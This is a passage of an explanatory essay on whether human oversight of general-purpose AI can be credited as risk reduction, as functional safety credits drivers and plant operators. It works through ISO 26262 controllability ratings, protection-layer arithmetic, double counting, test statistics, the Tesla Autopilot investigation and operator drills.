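# Can human oversight count as risk reduction for general-purpose AI?

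## What it means to credit a human with reducing risk

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with the equipment that keeps hazardous machines, such as cars and chemical plants, from hurting people. Engineers estimate how much harm a system could do, decide how much risk is tolerable, and specify safety equipment dependable enough to reduce the risk to that level. If someone is likely to step in and prevent the harm, they may accept less dependable equipment. This reduction in the requirement is called a credit. It is an open question whether the people who use and supervise general-purpose AI can justify one.

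Suppose a driver is on a curved exit ramp when her adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a set distance from the car ahead, fails to slow down. She sees the gap closing, knows what will happen if it closes completely, and can brake, but she may have only a second or two. Now suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer, shows its user a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse a command before it runs. This command would delete a folder he needs. He can take as long as he likes, and refusing takes one click, but he sees only a line of code that he may not understand, and nothing on the screen looks dangerous. Both people could prevent the harm. Experimenters can measure how often people in each situation actually do, and any credit for reducing risk depends on that rate.

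### The basic terms

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard in this field, IEC 61508, which the car industry has adapted for road vehicles. The standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. These definitions cover a deleted folder reasonably well, but anyone applying them to AI has to stretch the word "harm" somewhat to include a loan wrongly refused on a model's advice. The definitions already allow for human reactions, since a note explains that whether a hazardous event leads to harm depends on who is exposed to it and whether they can escape.

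A safety function is something a system does to reach or keep a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens, such as shutting off a pump before its tank runs dry. An integrity level is a grade for how dependable that function must be. The IEC standard's grades run from 1 to 4, and the car standard's run from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the most demanding. According to a note in the IEC standard's 1998 edition, which has since been replaced, "a person can be part of a safety-related system", for instance by reading a device and acting on what it shows.

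Engineers measure the dependability of a safeguard that has to act only occasionally by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability. A shut-off valve that sticks one time in a hundred has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 and a risk reduction factor of 100. A demand is an occasion when the hazard arises. If an agent asks permission to run 200 commands and one is harmful, the user has answered 200 prompts but faced only one demand. His answers to the other 199 are not evidence of whether he would have stopped a harmful command.

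### Two places in the calculation

A safety calculation can credit a person at the start, through a rating that lowers the integrity required of the equipment, as the car standard does. Engineers rate each hazardous event for its severity, for how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and for controllability, which is how likely the driver or others at risk are to avoid the harm, on a scale from C0 to C3. A table turns these ratings into an integrity level. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety regulator, worked through the exit-ramp case under the standard's first edition. The possible crash gets the top severity rating, but the situation is fairly uncommon, and the standard's examples rate the loss of a driver-assistance system as easy to control. The case therefore requires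 only ordinary quality management, with no integrity level. Other driving situations could still raise the final level, because the highest level found in any situation applies. Even so, Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the easy controllability rating, and noted that pilots have had trouble sharing control with cockpit automation.

Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of the car standard, engineers assign this rating during the hazard analysis, before they develop the safety concept. The expected human reaction therefore helps to set the target before anyone has designed the safeguards that must meet it.

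A person can also be credited as a safeguard that acts after something has gone wrong. Process plants commonly do this with layer of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each independent protection layer. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works regardless of what caused the hazard or whether other safeguards have failed, and a person can be one. Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, list human tasks under formal procedures among the measures that reduce risk, along with relief valves and firewalls.

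Rajeshkumar M. (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, gives an example. About once in ten years an operator closes the wrong valve, the level in a tank falls, and a pump seal may leak and injure someone. The plant tolerates that outcome once in a thousand years. A low-level alarm sounds first, and the analyst assumes that the operator's response to it fails one time in ten. The hazard therefore gets past the alarm 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year. An automatic trip has to reduce that to 0.001, so it may fail one time in ten. Without credit for the alarm response, the trip could fail only one time in a hundred, so crediting the human lets the plant install a trip that is ten times more likely to fail.

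The arithmetic is sound only if the person who answers the alarm is not the one who closed the valve. Rajeshkumar M. lists this among the conditions for credit, but the example mentions only "the operator", who could have done both.

### Why the same person cannot count twice

Suppose a driver brakes in time in nine out of ten cases, and without her the electronics would need a risk reduction factor of 100. An analyst first credits her braking by lowering the requirement to 10. To meet that requirement, the analyst then counts her braking again, as a protection layer with a factor of 10. On paper the electronics now need to contribute nothing, even though the driver supplies only a factor of 10 and 100 is needed.

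The mistake is to multiply the two failure rates as if the safeguards were independent. The chance that both fail is the chance that one fails times the chance that the other fails *given that the first has failed*. For two unrelated devices that each fail one time in ten, that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For the same driver counted twice, it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because a single lapse, such as looking at her phone, makes both entries fail.

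Some methods guard against this. Plants often use a risk graph, a decision chart whose inputs include the chance that people avoid the hazard. According to *Risk analysis graph (IEC 61511) method for a system*, a post on an automation forum, that input assumes that every protection system has already failed to respond. So if the control-room operator's response to an alarm counts as a protection layer, it must not also count toward the avoidance rating. A worker beside the tank who hears the leak and runs could still count toward that rating, because this is a different person relying on different cues.

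After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the authorities reviewed the layer of protection analyses that similar sites had submitted. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe the problems the review found, including confusion over which safeguards depend on one another. They ask for careful thought before anyone claims credit for an "independent" high-level alarm that relies on the same operator who is already monitoring the filling of the tank. They also warn of a less obvious form of double counting. Past error rates already reflect the precautions in force when they were recorded, so an analyst who lowers the rate again for those precautions counts them twice. Similarly, if a study of AI users tested an interface that highlighted risky commands, the measured result would already include the benefit of the highlighting.

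### A formula for the credit

Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes a complete protection layer with the words "detect – think – do", and observes that claims for operators often cover only the detecting. Those three steps need one more at each end for AI. The output has to reach a human in the first place, and what the human does has to have an effect. This gives a product of five terms:

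**harm prevented = coverage × chance of noticing × chance of judging rightly × chance of acting in time × chance that the action works**

Coverage is the share of harmful outputs or actions that reach a human before they take effect. Each later term is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. Coverage is incomplete if the coding agent deletes some folders without asking its user. When it does ask, he may approve the prompt without reading it and so notice nothing, or he may read it and wrongly conclude that the folder is temporary. He can easily act in time if the agent waits for his answer, but this is much harder if it keeps working while he reads. His refusal may also fail, for example if the agent then reaches the same result with a different command.

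The risk reduction factor follows directly, since whatever the human does not prevent gets through:

**risk reduction factor = 1 / (1 − harm prevented)**

| Harm prevented | Harm that gets through | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 |

A person who stops half of all harmful actions reduces risk by a factor of only 2. Rajeshkumar M. gives 10 as the typical limit for a plant operator, with a higher factor allowed only if a formal analysis of human reliability supports it. To reach 10 under the formula, the five terms must average about 98% each. If every term is 90%, the human prevents 59% of the harm and the factor is 2.4. Coverage also limits the factor. If only half of the harmful actions reach a human, the factor cannot exceed 2, however good the human is.

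Experiments rarely measure all five terms. A typical study shows people a set of outputs, some of them faulty, and measures the share of faulty ones they stop or correct. This catch rate usually combines noticing with judging, because a participant who lets a fault through may have missed it or may have seen it and thought it acceptable. A catch rate of 80% would by itself suggest that review reduces harm by a factor of 5. If only 60% of harmful outputs reach the reviewer, the harm prevented drops to 48% and the factor to 1.9, even if every correction is timely and effective.

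The formula treats all harmful cases as equally bad, so it overstates how much a reviewer reduces risk if they catch the trivial faults and miss the grave ones. It also leaves out the harm that people add. Rajeshkumar M. treats an operator's own mistakes as a cause of accidents, with their own frequency, and a reviewer who "corrects" a sound answer into a wrong one should be counted the same way.

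### Four people around an AI system

General-purpose AI means a model that can be used for many tasks its developer did not specify one by one. The main examples are large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to instructions. An agent is such a model using tools to take a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A safety function, whether or not it involves a human, addresses a specific hazardous event, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all of those events in advance. An operator credited with reducing risk by answering a tank alarm is credited only for that alarm. Similarly, someone who reliably spots dangerous file deletions has not shown that they can spot a wrong drug dose.

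"The human" in human oversight may be any of several people, and the five terms look different for each.

The *user* gives the instructions and receives the result. Users see much of what the system produces, but they often use it for things they cannot judge themselves.

The *professional reviewer* checks outputs as part of a job, like a doctor who reads a drafted reply to a patient before it goes out. Expertise helps reviewers judge outputs, but whether it helps them enough to notice errors on the hundredth draft of the day needs to be measured.

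The *deploying organisation's operator* supervises the system while it is in use and can restrict it or shut it down. This role is the closest counterpart to a plant's control-room operator. When one operator watches many conversations or agents at once, coverage depends on which ones the monitoring software flags.

The *affected person*, such as a job applicant whom a model has ranked last or a customer whose records an agent has erased, never sees the system. The car standard's definition of controllability, which Van Eikema Hommes quotes, includes people near the vehicle as well as those inside it. This is sensible because a pedestrian can see a car coming and get out of the way. The rejected applicant has no such chance to avoid harm, so coverage for the affected person is zero and they get no credit for reducing risk.

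One person may fill more than one of these roles. A programmer working alone with an agent is its user, reviewer and operator, and the rule against double counting applies to her as it does to the driver.

### What an unearned credit costs

Crediting a human with reducing risk allows other protections to be weaker. In the tank example, the credit for the alarm response allowed the plant to use a trip that fails one time in ten. Suppose the response actually fails half the time instead of one time in ten. The accident then happens 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. That is five times as often as the plant was willing to tolerate, but its paperwork still shows the target as met. Similarly, a company might let an AI agent work on its real files because users approve each command, instead of giving it an isolated copy where a bad command could do no damage. If users stop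 10% of the harmful commands, they reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.1, and nearly all of the risk that the isolated copy would have removed remains.

An analyst can keep the human in the system without crediting them with reducing risk. The driver still has a brake pedal and the user still has a prompt, but the analyst sets the strength of the other safeguards as if neither would help. Van Eikema Hommes describes a version of this for cars, where the most conservative course is to rely on severity alone when valid data on exposure and controllability are missing. Some in the car industry object that this would make systems more expensive, while others reply that large production volumes can absorb the cost.

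## How the car safety standard rates a driver's ability to avoid harm

Carmakers usually count on the driver to help avoid harm, and they use the car safety standard, ISO 26262, to decide how much. The standard covers only injuries to people caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. It doesn't cover damage to the car, or a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the road. Within those limits, engineers have a worked-out method for deciding how much risk reduction to credit to the driver, and they can test it on real drivers.

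### From a fault to an integrity level

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes how engineers rate hazards under the standard. They first describe what a system does, but not how they will build it. They then list the ways it could malfunction and consider each malfunction in different driving situations. A malfunction in a situation where it could hurt someone is a hazardous event, and engineers rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability.

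Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (situations the car is almost never in) to E4 (very frequent situations). Engineers do not estimate how often the fault will occur, because the integrity level they then assign will limit its frequency.

The usual thresholds for the controllability classes are shares of drivers, so each converts into a risk reduction factor:

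| Class | Description | Drivers who avoid the harm | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | Not specified |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | At least 100 |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% | At least 10 |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Fewer than 90% | No minimum |

C3 includes both faults where 89% of drivers could avoid harm and faults where none could. In either case, the drivers' ability does not lower the risk rating.

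Schildbach gives a shortcut that produces the same integrity levels as the standard's table. Add the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A total of 6 or less, or a zero in any of the three ratings, means ordinary quality management (QM), with no integrity level. For the highest severity, S3, the standard's table reads as follows:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
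| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The top left cell adds up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the bottom right to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and each step right or down adds one. At S2 every grade drops by one, and at S1 by two, so the shortcut holds for all 36 combinations of nonzero ratings. Half of the 36 get no integrity level. Much of this depends on controllability, since nine of the twelve combinations rated C3 need an integrity level, compared with three of the twelve rated C1.

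Suppose that lane-keeping electronics wrongly turn the steering wheel while the car is travelling at speed on a motorway. A crash could kill, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving is very common, so the exposure is E4. If the wheel jerks so hard that few drivers could hold the lane, the rating is C3 and the steering electronics must meet ASIL D. If at least 90% of drivers could hold it, the rating is C2 and the requirement drops to ASIL C. If the pull is so gentle that 99% could correct it, the rating is C1 and the requirement drops to ASIL B. Severity and exposure are the same in all three cases, so the two-grade drop comes entirely from how many drivers engineers expect to keep the car in its lane.

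The same sum shows how much the result in the exit-ramp case depended on the driver. The case was rated S3, E2 and either C0 or C1, and needed no integrity level. With a C3 rating, the total would have been 8 and the system would have needed ASIL B.

Schildbach also gives the limits on random hardware failures for each grade, which show how much the credit for driver control loosens the hardware requirement. Hardware may fail at most 10 times per billion hours of operation under ASIL D, and at most 100 times under ASIL C or B. In the steering example, assume for simplicity that every such failure happens on a motorway. A C3 rating allows 10 failures per billion hours, so there would be at most 10 crashes even if no driver recovered. A C2 rating allows 100 failures, and if drivers recovered in 90% of cases, there would still be 10 crashes, because their recoveries would exactly offset the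 tenfold higher failure rate. If they recovered in only half of cases, there would be 50 crashes.

That calculation leaves out software, which does not wear out or fail at random. Software errors mostly come from mistakes in the specification or the code, so the integrity level sets how rigorously people must develop and check the software. A generous controllability rating therefore also means less rigorous development, and nobody can express the difference as a failure rate.

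### Testing a rating with drivers

Engineers have little to test when they first assign a rating. Van Eikema Hommes explains that a driver's reaction depends on the design of the warning and the controls, and these details usually do not exist yet. She adds that running trials for each new vehicle takes a lot of time and money, and that results from an older model carry over only if the relevant factors are the same in both. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from a manufacturer, says that the standard offers a table of example situations, with assumptions about what a driver would do in each, but is less clear about how to build the evidence for a rating.

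Engineers often start with a pessimistic guess about controllability and revisit it later. *Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards* (2006) describes this practice for systems that can steer the wheels a little on their own. Early in a project, analysts very often use worst-case assumptions. Later they can ask much more exactly how far, and for how long, the wheels can depart from the direction the driver wants before the driver can no longer cope. A fault's controllability therefore depends on the system's design, and designers can make a fault easier to control by limiting how far a faulty motor can turn the wheels.

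European carmakers have used the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from the driver-assistance research project RESPONSE 3, to confirm ratings. Under the code, a manufacturer can support a C2 rating by testing ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system. Each driver experiences the fault and passes or fails by criteria based on objective measures. The manufacturer needs 20 valid trials, and all 20 drivers must pass.

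A perfect score from 20 people sounds like strong evidence. To see how strong it is, suppose that a share *p* of all drivers could control the fault. If the participants are a random sample, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

**chance that everyone passes = pⁿ**

If only 80% of drivers could control the fault, 20 out of 20 would pass about 1% of the time, so a perfect score makes 80% very hard to believe. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p*, the share of drivers who could control the fault, that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The lowest value not rejected is the 95% lower confidence bound. For a perfect score with 20 drivers, solving p²⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.861, so the test shows with 95% confidence that at least 86% of drivers could control the fault.

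This is enough for the 85% level that the code is meant to establish, but not for the 90% threshold for C2. An 86% share gives a risk reduction factor of only about 7. To show 90% with the same confidence, a manufacturer needs 29 successes out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047 while 0.9²⁸ is still 0.052. To show 99%, the threshold for C1, the manufacturer needs 299 out of 299.

| Share of drivers to be shown, with 95% confidence | Drivers needed if all pass | Drivers needed if one fails |
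|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to one fault in one driving situation. A manufacturer with dozens of hazardous events to rate would need thousands of drivers to establish C1 for all of them, so C1, the rating that lowers the requirement most, is also the least likely to be based on a test. The same arithmetic would apply to reviewers of AI output who are tested with planted errors.

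The 20-driver test can also fail designs that deserve their rating. If exactly 90% of drivers could control a fault, the design would deserve C2 but pass only 12% of the time. Even a design at the C1 threshold would fail 18% of the time. An engineer whose design fails may reasonably suspect bad luck and run the test again, but repeating it until every driver passes invalidates the guarantee. A design that only 85% of drivers can control has a 4% chance of passing a single test and an 11% chance of passing at least one of three.

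This assumes everyone agrees on what passing means. A driver who avoids the obstacle but forces another car to brake has not crashed, though few people would call that a success. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for scoring such cases. Trained raters watch video of a driver taking over from an automated system and score the takeover from 1 to 10. A perfect takeover scores 1, minor imprecision scores 2 or 3, driving errors such as braking too late score 4 to 6, endangering anyone scores 7 to 9, and a collision, leaving the road or losing control of the car scores 10.

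Reaction time alone can be misleading, though it is simpler to measure. Naujoks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers with more time available reacted later but then drove better. In their own study, 66 people spent 50 minutes in a simulated self-driving car. A crashed vehicle then appeared in their lane, seven seconds away, and the car handed over control. The raters' scores rose with the car's sideways acceleration (a correlation of 0.67) but had no statistically significant relationship with how quickly drivers put a hand on the wheel.

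The raters did not always agree. In an early trial, their agreement averaged 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers tightened the definitions, it reached 0.88 between two experienced raters and 0.67 among the three new raters who scored the simulator study. In 6 of the 66 cases, they were more than three points apart. Small disagreements matter in a test that allows no failures. If raters change their minds and fail one of 20 drivers they had passed, the lower bound drops from 86% to 78%.

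If a car hands over control so late that only an emergency stop can avoid harm, the raters score the situation as badly as if the driver had been slow, even when no driver could have done better. A controllability rating therefore describes how the driver and the car perform together, regardless of who is at fault. Likewise, it would make little sense to give an AI system credit for human oversight just because its users would be to blame if they failed.

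### What the rating takes for granted

According to Schildbach, the rating assumes an average driver in suitable condition with a standard driver's training. That is a fairly modest assumption for cars, because most countries require a licence and most drivers have practised braking and steering thousands of times before anything goes wrong. But it leaves out many people. ISO excludes electronic systems designed specifically for drivers with disabilities from the standard's scope, and a tired or frightened driver may do much worse than the average.

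The driver must also be able to perceive the fault. Drivers easily notice a steering wheel moving by itself because they can feel it, but other faults give no such signal until the danger is close. A later code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the European car industry's research body, requires developers to ask whether drivers can perceive the system's outputs quickly enough to react. Developers must also consider drivers who are colour-blind or hard of hearing, and whether an elderly driver or one with an acute medical problem could still control a failure.

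Noticing a danger doesn't help a driver if the fault that caused it also disabled the brakes or steering. The brake pedal and steering wheel have to work even when the electronics have failed. For this reason, EUCAR asks developers to check that a driver can switch off or override the system at any time, and that the way to do so is intuitive.

Finally, the driver has to know the vehicle and what it is doing. Someone who thinks the cruise control is on when it is off will wait in vain for the car to brake. This mistake, called mode confusion, can cause a crash without any component failing. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, gives real-world examples and discusses how to measure mode confusion.

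Engineers treat much of this under a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design has limits, or when people misuse it in ways its makers could have foreseen. EUCAR's code lists inattention to a driver-assistance system as an example of such misuse. The exit-ramp case arguably involves a design limit, because the cruise control's radar cannot detect far enough around the curve for the car to slow down. Most errors by general-purpose AI arguably come from design limits too. A language model that invents a drug dose is running normally, with no broken part to detect.

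The other assumptions do not usually hold for people using such a model either. Users do not have to pass a competence test, and an invented dose looks just like a correct one. The developer may also replace the model with a new version that makes different mistakes. Anyone applying a controllability rating to AI would have to measure it for particular users and errors, and again after each substantial change.

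### When nobody is expected to drive

Engineers classify driving automation by level. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. At levels 4 and 5 the car does not rely on a human driver while it is driving itself.

According to Schildbach, controllability generally rises to C3 from level 3 upwards, because the person inside may be unable to control the car, for example if they are blind or have no driving licence. The equipment then has to provide the safety that the driver no longer does. Under the sum rule, the motorway steering fault rises from ASIL B, with a C1 rating, to ASIL D, and the exit-ramp case rises from no integrity level to ASIL B.

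Schildbach notes that engineers using the standard have tacitly assumed that a faulty system is safe once it switches itself off. This assumption gives the driver further credit that isn't recorded in any table, since switching off cruise control is safe only because someone is there to take over. In a car without a driver, switching off the steering on a bend is about the most dangerous thing the electronics could do, so the system has to keep working after a fault. An AI agent that stops and waits for instructions when something goes wrong similarly relies on a person, unless stopping halfway through the task is harmless.

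Level 3 is hard to rate because the driver is present but not driving, and Schildbach's C3 rating differs from EUCAR's approach. EUCAR expects manufacturers to show that drivers can control the handover, first through expert assessments of a prototype and later through trials with customers. It also suggests monitoring whether the driver is drowsy or distracted, and finding out how a secondary task, such as using a phone, affects the time and quality of the takeover. But the car must also be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping, by itself if the driver does not respond. A manufacturer that builds this fallback well has much less need to claim credit for the driver, because the safety of the people inside does not depend on the driver responding in time.

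*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the controllability rating to cars with no driver by replacing the driver's ability to avoid harm with two properties of the vehicle. Several engineers from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, co-wrote the paper.

The first is transferability, the car's ability to hand control to a backup system that brings it to a safe state in time. Its classes run from T0, for a seamless backup that keeps everything working, to T3, for no usable backup. Shinde and colleagues base the class on the lower confidence bound of the success rate, as in the calculation for 20 drivers, because they consider the success rate alone statistically indefensible. Anyone who claims a class must also state the fault, the road conditions, the time available and the number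 of trials.

They also compare the class the design is meant to achieve with the class that tests support. Suppose a truck's backup can normally pull over onto the hard shoulder, which is rated T1. In roadworks where the shoulder is blocked, it can only stop in its lane, which is rated T2. The gap is one class, so the operator must qualify the claim, do more testing or keep the truck away from such roads. If the gap is two or more classes, the claim is invalid for those conditions.

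The second property, predictability, is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do, rated from P0 to P3. Shinde and colleagues judge it by whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that setting, whether its intention is clear, whether its signals match its movements and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of these four results determines the class. People also need time to respond. If a pedestrian has to commit to crossing three seconds from now and needs one second to respond, the truck must make its intention clear within the next two seconds.

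To combine the two ratings, they start with the transferability number and add a penalty of 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3, capping the total at 3. A truck rated T1 and P2 would be rated C2. They admit that this rule is a convention and that other rules would also work. They also set no numerical thresholds for their classes, leaving these to be calibrated for each type of vehicle and setting.

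Shinde and colleagues present the combined class as additional evidence that does not replace the standard's own rating or change how engineers determine the integrity level. But they also enter it in the controllability column, where a better class goes with a lower integrity level, so it could still influence the result. As a safeguard, they ban double counting. If engineers count the backup system when they rate controllability, they cannot count it again as a measure that meets the resulting requirement, unless it is part of the system as originally defined and they can justify assuming it will be available during the hazardous event.

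The proposal is a useful model for AI in one respect, because it shows that the rating can still be used without a human operator if someone identifies and tests what else will prevent the harm. It does not support giving credit for risk reduction to a human who is only nominally in charge.

### Supervised driver assistance

At level 2, the car does most of the driving, but the driver is still formally in charge and is there to step in when it makes a mistake. This is the closest thing on the road to a person supervising an AI agent. If drivers watched as closely as they do when driving themselves, the usual controllability ratings might still apply. EUCAR is wary of assuming this, and asks manufacturers to check that drivers do not trust a system too much and to keep monitoring, after it goes on sale, whether drivers misuse it or lose their driving skills. A trial with first-time users cannot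 measure how months of reliable performance will affect their attention.

The record of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, suggests the concern is justified. In August 2021 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. When it widened the investigation in June 2022, it reported that in the crashes for which it had video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes for which it had detailed data on the drivers' behaviour, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

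The regulator's closing summary, from April 2024, covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The regulator set aside 489, for instance because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 left it after the driver inadvertently switched off the steering function. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In 59 crashes the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

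It explained that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with an Autopilot that they could use in a wide range of conditions. Drivers came to expect more of the car than it could do. Under the five-part formula for human risk reduction, these drivers had the hazard in front of them, enough time and working brakes, but they still did not act. The failure was most likely in noticing the hazard, which a sensor that detects hands on the steering wheel does not measure.

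These figures do not give a controllability rating. The regulator examined crashes, so the figures leave out the many times a driver noticed a problem and braked. Without knowing how often Autopilot made a dangerous mistake, nobody can say whether drivers caught 50% of those mistakes or 99.9%. The crashes do show, however, that drivers should not get a good rating simply because they had several seconds to brake.

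Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis. It tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any time, and it has long argued that drivers crash less often per mile with Autopilot on than without it. That comparison is hard to interpret, since people use Autopilot largely on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile anyway. It also doesn't measure how well drivers catch the automation's mistakes. A car could be safer overall because its automation rarely makes mistakes, even if its driver hardly ever catches them.

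In December 2023 Tesla nevertheless agreed to recall about two million cars in the United States, saying it wanted to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and further checks on whether the driver was paying attention. When the regulator closed its investigation the following April, it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could then easily reverse.

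## How plants, aircraft, medical devices and weapons count an operator's action

Like a driver supervising Autopilot, a control-room operator at a chemical plant oversees equipment that does most of the work, and has to notice and correct it when it goes wrong. Plant analysts assign a probability to the operator failing, usually one in ten. Designers of medical devices, weapons and aircraft follow other rules, some of which let them count a person's action as risk reduction without assigning a probability of failure.

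### A reactor that loses its cooling water

*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the general safety standard. In the example, steam heats a reactor that makes plastic, and cooling water runs through a condenser connected to it. If the water stops, rising pressure can burst a column on top of the reactor and release flammable vapour.

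The plant had lost its cooling water once in 15 years, so the analysts cautiously assumed that this would happen once every 10 years. When the flow drops, an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the steam. If that fails, a relief valve should let the pressure out.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cooling water fails | 0.1 times a year |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails to open | 0.01 |
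| Column bursts | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year |

With these two safeguards, the column would burst once in 10,000 years. The analysts also count an automatic control that cuts the steam when the reactor gets too hot, precautions against sparks, and a rule that keeps most people out of the area. Each reduces the risk by a factor of 10, which brings the estimate down to one harmful fire in 10 million years. That already meets the company's target, but the analysts add a cheap automatic shut-off for the steam, with a failure probability of 0.01. The final estimate for this cause is one fire in a billion years, compared with one in 100 million years without the operator.

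The relief valve's failure rate of one in 100 is better supported than the operator's 0.1. Staff remove and test the valve every year, and in 15 years they have never found it blocked. Showing a rate of one in 100 from tests alone would take 299 clean results at 95% confidence, but the 15 tests are still direct evidence about the valve. The analysts agree on 0.1 for the operator because someone is always in the control room. That shows that a person is there to hear the alarm, but not how often that person responds correctly.

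The example also shows how an analyst can carry credit for an operator's action over to a case where it may not apply. The column could also burst because the steam control fails and overheats the reactor. The analysts remove their credit for the automatic control, since it is now the cause, but keep the credit for the operator's response to the alarm. Yet the alarm they described measures cooling water, which would still be flowing normally. The reactor also has a pressure alarm that might alert the operator, but the analysts do not say that they switched to it. If no alarm sounded, the operator's credit would not apply, and their estimate for this cause would be ten times too low.

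### What the operator must have

Under the draft standard, a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it reduces the risk at least tenfold, addresses one particular hazardous event, works independently of the other layers, performs dependably and can be checked regularly. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) and *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) explain how these requirements apply when the safeguard is a person.

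The alarm must not depend on whatever has already failed. If a faulty level gauge causes a tank to overfill, an alarm that reads the same gauge won't sound. The operator who responds also can't be the person who caused the problem. Bridges explains that whatever led to the first error, such as fatigue, distraction or poor instructions, is probably still there when the alarm sounds. Bridges and Clark normally exclude that person's whole workgroup, including supervisors, because colleagues soon come to trust each other's work. They make an exception when enough time or distance separates the error and the response, or when the alarm keeps repeating.

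The operator needs a written guide for responding to the alarm. Bridges recommends a troubleshooting guide over a fixed sequence of steps, because nobody can predict what state the rest of the plant will be in. The guide should help the operator decide whether the alarm is real, find the cause, and fix or bypass the problem. Since there may be no time to read it during an emergency, operators also have to practise until the response is automatic.

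Operators must also be physically able to do the job. Bridges and Clark warn that some hand-operated valves take several people more than an hour to close. An analyst who checks only whether the operator knows which valve to turn would miss this.

Finally, the plant must test whether operators succeed. Bridges and Clark say that a procedure and a training programme are not enough to justify a failure probability of 0.1. They report drills at three chemical plants, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, in which a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. In 98 tests covering 12 kinds of alarm, every operator took the right action in time, usually within two to seven minutes.

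If the 98 tests were a random sample of one kind of task, they would show with 95% confidence that operators succeed at least 97% of the time. The evidence for any single alarm is much weaker, because each was tested only 5 to 12 times. Five successes in five tests are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The plants therefore have to assume that similar alarms are equally easy to handle. That is reasonable for two temperature alarms with the same response, but it would be much harder to defend for the varied mistakes of a general-purpose AI.

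The operator also didn't have to notice or identify the alarm, because the card stated that one had sounded and which one it was. Bridges and Clark acknowledge that the drills did not measure whether operators would notice a real alarm. They also suggest doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, but the observed rate was zero, so doubling it has no effect. Doubling the upper limit of 3% would be more cautious, and gives 6% before any allowance for missed alarms.

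Testing at this scale takes a reasonable amount of time. Bridges and Clark consider a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms that need a human response. Testing every operator on every alarm once a year would take 2,600 drills, or about 22 hours per operator. If all the alarms were similar enough to treat as one group, 131 randomly chosen drills would be enough, at about an hour per operator. Eight failures, or four if the plant allows for stress, would then invalidate the credit for all 130 alarms.

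### From no credit to a factor of 100

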